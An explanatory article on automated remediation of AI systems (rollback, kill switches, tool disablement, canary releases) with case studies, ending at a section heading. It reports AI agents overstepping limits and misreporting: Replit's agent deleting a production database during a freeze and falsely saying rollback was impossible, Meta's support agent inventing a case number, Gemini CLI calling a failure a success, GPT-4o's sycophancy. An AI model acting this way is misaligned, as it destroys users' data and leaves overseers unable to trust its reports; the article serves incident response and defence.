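# Automated remediation of AI systems: rollback, kill switches, circuit breakers and the limits set by policy

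## What is automated remediation of an AI system?

Automated remediation is a change that software makes to a running system in response to a detected fault, without waiting for a person to carry it out. In an AI system, such as a chatbot that answers customers, the software may restore an earlier version of the model, disconnect the chatbot from a payment service or stop it altogether. Operators of websites and cloud services automated such repairs long before they ran language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Some terms are older, such as "kill switch", which first referred to the emergency stop on industrial machines. AI systems are harder to repair this way than ordinary web services, partly because more of their parts can fail separately and partly because a failing chatbot usually keeps answering.

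### An incident at Instagram

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool, and Instagram's owner, Meta, switched the tool off. Meta's account of the response mentions no automatic trigger, so people probably carried it out. The response included all the stages that software would have to handle in automated remediation.

The tool, High Touch Support, helped users who were locked out of their accounts and would email them a password-reset link on request. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, traces the fault to a separate piece of code that failed to check whether the email address a person gave matched the one on file. An attacker could give their own address, receive the link for a stranger's account and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity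 besides the password).

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the start of the breach at 17 April and its discovery at 31 May, 44 days later. Security researchers were posting about the attack on X that same weekend, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), and Telegram users had reportedly discussed it since March. Ordinary monitoring would have had little to detect. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that when an attacker talks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network records one more request with status code 200, the code for success. An alarm that compared the address on each outgoing link with the address on file would have gone off at the first misdirected link, but the engineers had left out that check.

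Meta closed its AI support tool, which honest users also needed, on the day it identified the exploitation. That day it also voided every outstanding reset link that the faulty code had produced, and it then required users of all potentially affected accounts to authenticate again. Meta maintained that the tool had worked as intended and that the bug was in the code behind it, but closed the tool because attackers were getting in through it. Operators often respond by switching off what they can reach, which may not be the part at fault.

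Verification means confirming that the harm has stopped, and reports about the Instagram hijacks conflict on this point. A Meta vice-president declared the issue resolved on 1 June. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* then reported that Jane Manchun Wong, known for reverse-engineering apps, had lost control of an account after Meta's assurance. Some Telegram users claimed that Meta had merely removed the button that opened the tool, and that scripts could still reach the interface behind it. That claim is unconfirmed, and Meta wrote on 5 June that it had removed the vulnerable code path from production. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, also mentions reports that hijacks continued while Meta was already notifying victims. Retrying the attack by every route, including direct requests to the interface, would settle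 such a dispute.

People had to do the rest. Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. It counted 20,225 affected people, which SecurityWeek noted was an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets. An automated response would have to hand the same work to people, along with the logs and the list of accounts, and that handover can fail without anyone noticing. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a Facebook user who asked Meta's support agent for a human in April 2026 and received a case number. When questioned, the agent said that the number was fake and that it had opened no ticket. It is safest to count a handover as done only once a person has acknowledged it.

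### The parts and the responses

Meta had one obvious thing to switch off, but the operator of a larger AI system has several parts to choose from. The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The system prompt is the standing instruction that the operator places ahead of every conversation. Tools are the programs and services that the model can call, and credentials give it access to them. Many systems also have a retrieval index, which is a searchable store of documents that the system uses for its answers, and a memory of notes from earlier sessions. If the model chooses and takes actions through tools over several steps, the system is an AI agent, and many copies of it may be running at once.

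| Part | Example of a fault | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A new version gives worse answers than the old one | Rollback to the old version |
| System prompt and settings | A new instruction makes the chatbot behave oddly | Rollback of the text or setting |
| Tools and credentials | An agent deletes or sends things it should not | Tool disablement, read-only access, revoked credentials |
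| Retrieval index | A planted document turns up in answers | Index quarantine |
| Stored memory | A false note from one session steers later ones | Removal of the note, or a copy of the memory from before it |
| Running agents | An agent repeats an action without end | Circuit breaker or kill switch |

Rollback returns a system, or part of it, to an earlier version or state. Tool disablement removes an agent's ability to call a particular program, service or interface. Index quarantine takes all or part of a retrieval index out of use but keeps it for inspection. A circuit breaker automatically halts an operation when a measurement crosses a threshold, and may later test whether to resume it. A kill switch immediately stops a system or component, which stays stopped until someone restores it.

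Replacing the model is often the wrong response to an incident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with hidden faults that stay inactive in an agent until triggered, warns that an incident may continue after the model is replaced, because the harmful instruction may be stored in a tool description, a memory database or an index. A restored agent may also copy the fault back from another agent that still has it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) accordingly has separate playbooks for poisoned training data, malicious prompts, corrupted memory and poisoned retrieval documents.

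Operators often don't know at first which part of the system caused a problem. In that case, *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends restricting the agent before looking for the cause, by revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic and making shared storage read-only. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, gives similar advice and also recommends freezing the agent's queue of pending work and saving a snapshot for investigators. When the symptoms suggest a cause, the response can be narrower. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises operators who suspect misuse of tools to disable the tools or make them read-only, and those who suspect a particular plugin to disable it.

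A narrower response has a smaller blast radius, which is the set of users, services and data that a fault or a failed repair could affect. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem criticising the company. In a statement reprinted by Fortune (2024), DPD blamed an error after a system update and said it had disabled "the AI element". Operators can limit an update's blast radius from the start with a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version to compare it with the old one.

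### Who repairs, and who decides

Most automated remediation is conventional software that follows a fixed rule someone wrote in advance. For example, if the error rate stays above 5% for three minutes, the software restores the previous version.

A remediation agent, by contrast, is an AI agent that diagnoses and repairs faults in a computer system, which may itself contain no AI. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, built four prototypes that managed virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud, each through a different interface. On tasks that changed an existing machine, the closest to repair, success rates ranged from 33% to 67%. Three of the four failed when a change required saving the machine's image, destroying the machine and rebuilding it. The prototypes used models of the GPT-4 generation, so the percentages are out of date,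 but an agent that composes its own repair can still stop halfway through an untested sequence.

The two kinds overlap when an agent repairs damage it caused. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) lets developers write rules that name a tool, describe an incident in plain language and prescribe a remedy. In the paper's example, an agent that has just run some code checks whether a copy of a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, looks for others and abandons the original task. It then writes itself a new rule to block similar plans. AIR detected more than 90% of incidents and remedied more than 95% across a coding agent, an agent acting in a physical or simulated environment and one operating a graphical desktop.

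In *Remediation*, Vanlightly doubts that agents can be trusted with this. He cites Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that tried to create a folder, failed, treated the failure as a success and then moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder. The agent could not recover the files because its record of events was wrong from the first step. AIR partly addresses this objection by making the agent inspect the actual state of its environment. But the same model still interprets the results of that inspection, and it looks only for incidents that a rule describes.

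Either kind of automation can require a person's approval or run under a person's supervision. At an approval gate, the software waits for consent before it acts. Under supervision, it acts without waiting, and a person can stop or reverse the action. If nobody is available to respond, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, while a supervised action goes ahead and stands. Approval gates delay every response, and people who face many requests start approving them unread, which makes the gates less safe than they look. Operators commonly mix the two approaches. For example, they may let software disable a tool on its own but require consent before it restores a database. Policy-as-code expresses such rules in a form that a program called a policy engine evaluates before each action. Someone must also decide whether the system allows actions (fail-open) or refuses them (fail-closed) when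 the engine is down.

When remediation runs without an approval gate, people still exercise judgement, but they do so earlier. PurpleSec's *AI Incident Response*, a security vendor's glossary, defines automated containment as a set of actions that people authorise in advance and that run without further approval "when specific signals fire".

### What a response can undo

Disabling a tool is reversible, since the operator can switch it back on and loses only the time it was off. Quarantining an index is reversible until someone deletes it. The Isle of Man centre advises that containment in general should be reversible and should prioritize stopping the harm.

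Some effects of a partly reversible action remain after it is undone. A revoked credential can be replaced within minutes, but other programs that relied on it fail in the meantime. Rolling back a chatbot restores the software but doesn't change what customers have already read. In 2026 the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap sent a customer an email with a typo that made a small price rise look like a doubling, and its AI agent confirmed the wrong price. Mitchell recounts that the company shut the agent down but still had to write to the customer with a correction. In 2024 Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's wrong information, despite arguing that the bot was responsible for its own actions. Courts, regulators and insurers now make businesses pay for such errors, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). MarTech's *Bad AI customer agent bots are a growing brand risk*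 cites a survey by Sinch, a vendor of messaging software, in which three in four enterprises had already rolled back a deployed AI agent.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read or deleting a file that has no backup. Vanlightly stresses that preparation often determines whether a deletion can be reversed. Recovery is possible with a journal that records each operation before it happens, old versions that can't be overwritten, or read-only backups. He also cites an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a freeze on changes and then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration, because a hostile agent may also attack the backups.

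### When to act without waiting

Suppose an alarm goes off and software could respond at once or leave the matter to a person. Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, h the harm per minute from a real fault, d the minutes a person needs and c the cost of acting wrongly. Waiting costs h × d if the fault is real and nothing if it is not. Acting at once costs c if the alarm is false. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when

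p × h × d > (1 − p) × c

and the two options break even at p = c / (c + h × d). With harm of $1,000 a minute, a delay of 20 minutes and a cost of $50,000 for a mistaken shutdown, that is 50,000 / 70,000, or about 0.71. Below that probability it is better to wait.

Twenty minutes is a fair guess for a well-staffed service. In January 2024 a new release broke the routing of requests to ChatGPT for 15 minutes, from 4:19 to 4:34 pm, and in that time staff found the cause and rolled back two services, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting API and ChatGPT* (2024). The formula excludes Instagram's 44 days because d is measured from the alarm, and no response can start until a person or a system notices the fault.

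The rule assumes that the action ends the harm. If it works only half the time, and a person has to stop the harm in the other half, the break-even point in the example rises to 0.83. The rule also assumes that the person would decide correctly, which makes waiting look better than it is. If the person would mistake one false alarm in five for a real one and order the same needless shutdown, the break-even point falls to 0.67. Being able to reverse a shutdown quickly lowers c. If a needless shutdown costs $500 a minute and a supervisor reverses it within ten minutes, c is $5,000 and software should act on any alarm that is more than 20% likely to be true.

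Even 20% is hard for many alarms to reach. For example, a detector might check the system once a minute, catch 99% of faults and raise a false alarm in 1% of fault-free minutes. If one minute in 1,000 contains a fault, then 100,000 minutes (about ten weeks) include 100 faulty minutes, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 fault-free minutes. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are true, or 9%. The detector is accurate by ordinary standards, but faults are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by about ten to one.

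To reach the 0.71 of the first example, the same detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,500 instead of one in 100. A simpler remedy is to wait for a second alarm. If a real fault lasts into the next minute and the detector's errors are independent from one minute to the next, two alarms in a row are true about 91% of the time, but waiting allows one more minute of harm. The independence assumption is doubtful, because whatever confused the detector once, such as an unusual burst of traffic, is probably still there a minute later. A single alarm has only a 9% chance of being true, so if delay during a real fault would cause $20,000 of harm, acting at once is worthwhile only if a mistaken intervention costs less than about $2,000. Switching off one tool for a few minutes may well cost less than that, but taking a whole service offline seldom will.

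## How does a rollback work, and what can it not undo?

After a bad release, operators usually think of rollback first, because the previous version worked and they can return to it without first diagnosing the new one. Software can do this automatically if the old version is still available and some measurement shows that the new one is worse. But in April 2025, a faulty OpenAI model scored better on the company's measurements than the model it replaced. Rollback can also make a fault worse, as it did when a trading firm returned to its old software in 2012. And restoring an AI agent does not undo the messages it has sent or the bills it has paid.

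### The steps of an automatic rollback

Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes automatic rollback in SageMaker, its service for running machine-learning models. An application sends requests to an endpoint, a fixed network address, and a group of servers behind it (a fleet) runs the model. To release a new version, the customer gives SageMaker a new named configuration and leaves the old one unchanged.

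AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* describes how SageMaker starts a second fleet with the new version while the old fleet keeps running. SageMaker sends a portion of the traffic, for example 25%, to part of the new fleet, called the canary, and alarms monitor the results during a "baking period". If any alarm goes off, SageMaker returns all traffic to the old fleet. Otherwise, it moves the remaining traffic to the new fleet and, after a second baking period, shuts down the old one. In AWS's sample settings, the canary uses 30% of the new fleet's capacity and each waiting period lasts ten minutes.

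Rollback is quick while the old fleet is still running, because SageMaker only has to redirect requests and no server has to load a model. Once the old fleet has shut down, going back requires a new deployment. With the sample settings, the customer therefore has about 20 minutes from the first canary request in which rollback is nearly instant.

Customers can also move all traffic at once, move it in equal steps, or replace servers in batches, according to AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production*. Endpoints that run software from AWS's marketplace or use one of its older AI chips get less protection. AWS warns that they switch all at once, with no final baking period.

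AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* says that automatic rollback works only if the customer sets up alarms. It offers two sample alarms, one for failed requests and one for slow responses. Neither would catch a chatbot that responds quickly but quotes the wrong price. Both also treat missing data as healthy, so if the measurements stop arriving, the alarm does not go off and the release goes ahead.

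The sample alarm for failed requests looks at two ten-minute periods, but the sample canary lasts only ten minutes. If a customer used them together, all traffic would move to the new version before the alarm had two full periods of canary data. The alarm also counts failures from both fleets, so failures in the old version can abort a good release.

Finally, the operator checks that the old version is answering requests and that the measurement that triggered the alarm has returned to normal. If errors stay high after the rollback, the release probably wasn't the cause, and something both versions depend on, such as a database, may have failed at the same moment.

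### How much traffic a canary needs

A canary can only reveal a fault that occurs often enough to show up in the traffic it receives. Let p₁ be the old version's error rate and p₂ the new one's. The number of requests n that each version must handle before a comparison is reliable is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant, 7.84, is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the test reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test catches a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 requests for each version.

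| Error rate, old and new | Requests per version | Time at 50 a minute per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 6 minutes |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 46 minutes |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 8 hours |
| 1% and 1.1% | 163,000 | 2.3 days |
| 1 and 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 33 days |

To detect that a low error rate has doubled, the test needs roughly 46 failures from the new version and 23 from the old, whatever the starting rate. These failures take longer to accumulate when the rate is lower.

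At 50 requests a minute, AWS's ten-minute canary sample contains 500 requests. With so few, the test would miss an increase in the error rate from 1% to 2% about three times in four. The error rate would have to reach about 3.7% for the test to catch the increase 80% of the time. A busy service can collect enough requests in seconds, but ten minutes may be nearly useless for a customer with little traffic.

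Operators can shorten the wait a little by using all the traffic that the old version handles. If the canary gets 5% of requests, the old version gets 19 times as many, enough to measure its error rate very precisely. The canary then needs about 1,600 requests, which take 32 minutes, instead of 2,300. False alarms limit how quickly operators can act on the results. At 5% significance, about one harmless release in 40 looks significantly worse by chance (another one in 40 looks better). Software that repeats the test every minute and acts on the first bad result will reverse many more.

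Few operators would hold back a release for 33 days, so for rare faults they rely on tests before release, running both versions on a stored collection of difficult cases. If those cases provoke the fault 1% of the time instead of once in 100,000, 2,300 trials are again enough, and the operator can run them in an afternoon. But somebody has to anticipate the fault to collect the cases.

### The GPT-4o update

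On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

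OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

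OpenAI went with the numbers over the testers' unease and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It attributes the decision to the company and names no individual.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI suspects that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A bigger canary would not have helped, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and more traffic would probably have shown with greater confidence that users liked the new model. Software that compared versions by ratings might even have classified the eventual rollback as a bad release.

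OpenAI staff watched the update for two days after launch and concluded on Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. They began the full rollback on Monday, and it took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Servers can pick up a new prompt almost at once because it is a short text, but restoring an old model at this scale means loading its weights onto a very large number of machines that are busy answering users.

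The rollback also came too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement. It finished about four days after the release was completed.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider a trial phase for volunteers and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These measures are meant to stop a bad model before release or to explain updates better, and none of them would trigger a rollback automatically.

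### Parts that must go back together

OpenAI changed a prompt first and then a model. In a system with more parts, restoring only one can cause a fault that neither the old version nor the new one had.

Suppose a new release of a support chatbot includes a new refund service that takes amounts in cents instead of dollars. The tool definition, the text describing how the model should call the service, changes to match. If the operator restores the old definition but leaves the new service running, a customer owed $50 will get 50 cents. Alarms for failed requests won't go off, because every refund goes through.

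A retrieval index can fail in a similar way. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question too, and the search picks the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. Lists from different embedding models are not comparable, so if a rollback restores the old embedding model but keeps the index built with the new one, the search returns more or less arbitrary documents. If the two models produce lists of different lengths, the search fails outright, which is easy to spot. Operators can replace the chat model without rebuilding the index, because the chat model uses the retrieved text, not the numbers.

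Prompts depend less on a particular model's weights, but an instruction that makes one model less flattering could make its predecessor curt. Operators should therefore remove an emergency prompt patch when they restore the old model.

The usual protection is to give the whole set one release number, restore everything under that number together, and keep the old index until the new release has been shown to work. Code and data should also be versioned and restored together. Neon, a database company, recommends saving a snapshot of the database every time an AI agent modifies an application, because old code may not work with tables that the agent has since rearranged.

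Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, restored an incompatible set on 1 August 2012, in a rollback done by hand and involving no AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had installed new trading software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to orders, that years earlier had switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and in 2005 had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete.

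When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which, without its counter, kept buying and selling. Staff searched for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers as well.

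The old software had been harmless for years only because no orders with that flag reached it. Knight restored it while orders with that flag were still arriving. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC does not specify how much of the loss came from the original fault and how much from the rollback. It did fault Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the system would have stopped the orders whichever version was at fault. Copying the new software to the eighth server would also have worked, but nobody knew then that it was missing.

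### When the fault keeps coming back

Sometimes operators have an earlier version that works but can't keep it in place. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had this problem on 18 November 2025. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a bot. The model relies on a "feature file", which lists the visitor traits it uses. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it across its whole network so that the model can respond to new attacks.

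*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), written by the company's chief executive, traces the outage to a change in database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries when building a file that normally listed about 60 features. The file then exceeded the fixed limit of 200 features in the software that read it. The software crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers' sites saw error pages. The model's weights were not at fault, so restoring an older model would not have fixed the outage.

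Engineers were slow to find the cause because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, and the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down too, and some of the team suspected an attack.

According to the post's timeline, the first errors on customers' traffic appeared at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. At 13:05 engineers moved two internal services to an older version of the traffic software, which had the same fault but did less damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. At 14:24 they stopped the system from generating and distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had put a known good file in place across the network. The replacement took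 six minutes, after almost three hours of diagnosis and preparation.

They needed to stop the generator before they replaced the file. Otherwise the next run, at most five minutes later, would have overwritten the good file with a bad one. An automatic rollback that restored only the file would have had to restore it again and again, and could have logged each brief recovery as a successful repair.

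An alarm triggered only by error codes would have missed the failure in Cloudflare's older software, which didn't crash on the oversized file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots would have blocked people as well.

Disruption continued after the file was restored. A backlog of login attempts, made larger by retries, slowed the customer dashboard until about 15:30, and the last services returned to normal at 17:06. Among other fixes, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users. A size check before distribution would have made the rollback unnecessary by keeping the previous file in use.

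### Undoing what an agent has done

An operator can return a model or a file to its old state because the operator controls every copy. An agent changes things that other people and systems also use. Operators have two main methods for handling those changes, snapshots and compensating actions.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that Rubrik, a data-security company, released a "rewind" product in August 2025 that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. Restoring a snapshot discards every change made after it. If an agent deletes 40 customer records at 10:00 and customers place 200 genuine orders by 10:30, restoring a snapshot from just before 10:00 recovers the records but loses the orders. The operator can avoid this by restoring the snapshot separately and copying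 only the 40 records back into the live system, but that takes longer and somebody has to know which records are missing.

A compensating action cancels the effect of an earlier one, as a refund cancels a payment. It preserves work done since the earlier action, but someone has to know exactly what the agent changed. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that conventional scripts should carry out critical changes on an agent's behalf, partly because a script can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation. When several steps depend on each other, the compensating actions normally run in reverse order. For example, an agent that has booked a room and then charged the guest should refund the charge before it cancels the booking. Otherwise, a failure between the two steps could leave the guest charged for a room they no longer have.

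| What the agent did | Way back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote a record | Snapshot or undo file | Decisions that people based on the wrong record |
| Charged a card | Refund | Fees, and days without the money |
| Made a bank transfer | A request to return the money | The whole loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Sent an email | A correction | A reader who has already acted on the first message |
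| Published a password | A new password | Whatever an intruder copied in the meantime |

Rubrik's Devvret Rishi told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. Delaying such an action can give people time to cancel it, as when an email waits five minutes in an outbox before it is sent. CJ Combs, a consultant, used a similar arrangement for a cleaning company whose agent updated records of completed jobs. A second agent holds new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can reverse a mistaken overwrite before it affects anyone's pay.

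Restoring the agent itself is also risky, because its saved memory may predate an action it has already taken. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and its server crashes before the agent records the payment. The operator restores the last saved state, in which the bill is unpaid, and the agent pays again. AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, describes this case and proposes making the payment service idempotent, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The agent attaches a unique number to each payment, and the service ignores any payment whose number it has already processed.

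The opposite mismatch occurs when the operator restarts the agent but does not undo the damage it caused. Neon points out that if an agent has deleted a table, the operator must repair the data before running the prompt again. Neon therefore advises developers to save the agent's memory and the database at the same moment, and to restore both. The operator must still check anything outside the database against what actually happened.

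### The Replit deletion

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database in July 2025 and told him, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything, but this restriction existed only as an instruction in the conversation. The agent had direct access to the live data because development and production shared a database, which Lemkin's company, SaaStr, had not realised.

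Replit had already launched a recovery feature that saved an application's code and data together as checkpoints, according to Neon, which supplied the database technology. The Stack quoted Replit's documentation, which described rollbacks as covering database changes. The agent had no access to those documents, according to SaaStr, and asserted that it had destroyed every version of the database. A Replit spokesman told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

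An agent's statement about what it can undo is a prediction by the same model that made the mistake. Vanlightly therefore argues for recovery mechanisms that don't depend on the agent's own state. In Lemkin's case, this was a restore function he could operate himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand even though a good copy was in storage.

Within days, Replit began giving each application separate development and production databases, restricted the agent to the development database by default, and made the agent search the documentation before advising users on recovery. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a true freeze.

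The separation makes a repeat less likely but recovery more complicated. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. Production data must be restored separately, to a chosen point in time, so a user who lost a production database today and used only the rollback button would recover the old code but not the data.

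## How are a faulty tool and a contaminated index taken out of service?

Rolling back a model does not fix a stolen tool credential or false documents planted in a retrieval index, because the older model will use the same tool and read the same documents. The operator has to disable the tool or clean the index. Disabling a tool takes seconds, but how much it stops depends on where the operator cuts the connection. Cleaning an index is harder, because its text survives in saved answers, summaries and agents' memories, and because customers need the good documents in the same index.

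### Four places to cut off a tool

Suppose a support agent can issue refunds. With each request, the operator's software sends the model a list of available tools, and the model replies with the name of the refund tool and an amount. A gateway, a program that carries calls between agents and services, forwards the call to the payment service with a credential. The service checks the credential and pays the refund. The operator can cut off access to the refund tool at any of these points.

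| Where the operator cuts | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The agent no longer sees the tool | Other agents with their own lists, and anyone who calls the service directly |
| Gateway | Every call through that gateway | Scripts and thieves that bypass the gateway |
| Credential | Everyone who uses that credential, including a thief | Cached permissions until they expire, and other credentials for the same service |
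| Service | All new use by anyone | Copies of data that people have already taken |

Taking the tool off the list disrupts the agent least, because the model plans without it and can tell a customer that refunds are unavailable. It is also the weakest measure, because a model that used the tool earlier in a conversation may call it again by name, and the call will succeed unless the software behind the list rejects it. A block at the gateway rejects the call, but if the tool stays on the list, the model may keep trying it or look for another way to reach the payment service, such as a general tool for running code. It makes sense to take the tool off the list and block it at the gateway.

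Neither measure stops a thief who has copied the credential. Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on a customer's account at another company without the customer's password. The program receives an access token, which usually expires soon, and a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. The operator has to revoke both, or anyone holding the refresh token can get a new access token. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. An agent that issues ten refunds a minute could issue up to 600 more with a one-hour token.

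Revocation also stops healthy agents that share the credential, so it is better to give each agent its own beforehand.

None of the four cuts reliably stops a call that the service has already accepted. A refund in progress may still go through, and a long database job may finish even if the operator terminates the agent that started it. Somebody has to cancel the job at the service or reverse its effects.

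### The Salesloft Drift incident

In August and September 2025, several companies disabled the AI chatbot Drift at different points. Businesses put Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, on their websites and connect it to other systems, such as Salesforce, where they keep client records. Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. Someone stole the tokens, but the chatbot itself did not misbehave. The companies' notices describe a response by people and don't mention an automatic trigger.

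According to the notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to the company's GitHub account, which holds its code, from March to June. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. In Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from Salesforce accounts to between 8 and 18 August at least. The thief exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords and access keys. Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

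On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. Salesloft then asked administrators to reconnect, which put new tokens into the same product. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, later published a timeline of the intrusion that runs from 22 March to 5 September, so Salesloft probably asked customers to reconnect before it had secured the place the old tokens had leaked from. Salesloft's notices don't mention any theft of the new tokens.

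The revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft had said that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. But on 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had used other tokens, for the Drift Email feature, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. It also advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that its Salesforce data was safe but Drift Email had exposed one email account.

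Some customers had connected Drift to other companies' services with API keys, secret codes that they had created in those services and entered into Drift. Salesloft could not revoke these keys centrally, so it told customers to revoke them one application at a time.

Salesforce meanwhile blocked the connection on its own side, disabling Drift at 04:09 UTC on 28 August, according to its timestamped log, *Security Advisory* (2025). (Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give 27 August, presumably because it was still the 27th in California.) By 19:16 UTC, Salesforce had disabled every other Salesloft app. Salesloft had seen no malicious activity in those apps and called the measure precautionary. But the intruder had been inside Salesloft's code repository, and nobody had yet verified that Drift was separate from the main platform. Mandiant later verified the separation and found only limited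 reconnaissance in the main application.

Salesloft's customers therefore lost a working service for ten days. Their calls and emails no longer appeared in Salesforce, they could not import records from it, and automated steps that depended on Salesforce data did not run. The cut seems to have surprised Salesloft's own support staff. According to its status page, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), the company was investigating reports of disconnections 43 minutes after Salesforce announced the cause. Orum, another vendor, warned customers in *Salesforce and Salesloft* (2025) that they might see errors and that Orum was not responsible for them.

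Salesloft's AI agents kept working. The company told customers that the agents were "not impacted" and would use data from before the cut. One of these agents summarises sales deals. If a customer cancelled a deal in Salesforce on 30 August, the agent could still have described it as open on 5 September, with no error message.

On 5 September Salesloft took Drift itself offline, and the chatbot disappeared from customers' websites until 16 September. Salesforce restored the other Salesloft apps on 7 September but kept Drift disabled "until further notice". Reconnecting was slow because the two systems had been recording changes separately, and Salesloft's staff had to reconcile each customer's data before synchronisation could resume. None of these steps could recover the exported records, so customers had to search their own data for, and replace, any passwords and keys that the thief might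 have found.

Platforms still disable connections this way. In June 2026 Salesforce cut off another outside product, Klue Battlecards (Salesforce, 2026). A month later its engineers accidentally broke a Marketing Cloud service for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools) when they retired an old service and removed a network route that the two shared. Connections failed for just over six hours, according to Salesforce, until staff redeployed the route. An operator who disables a tool in a hurry can also break other services if nobody has listed what else uses the connection.

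### Quarantining part of an index

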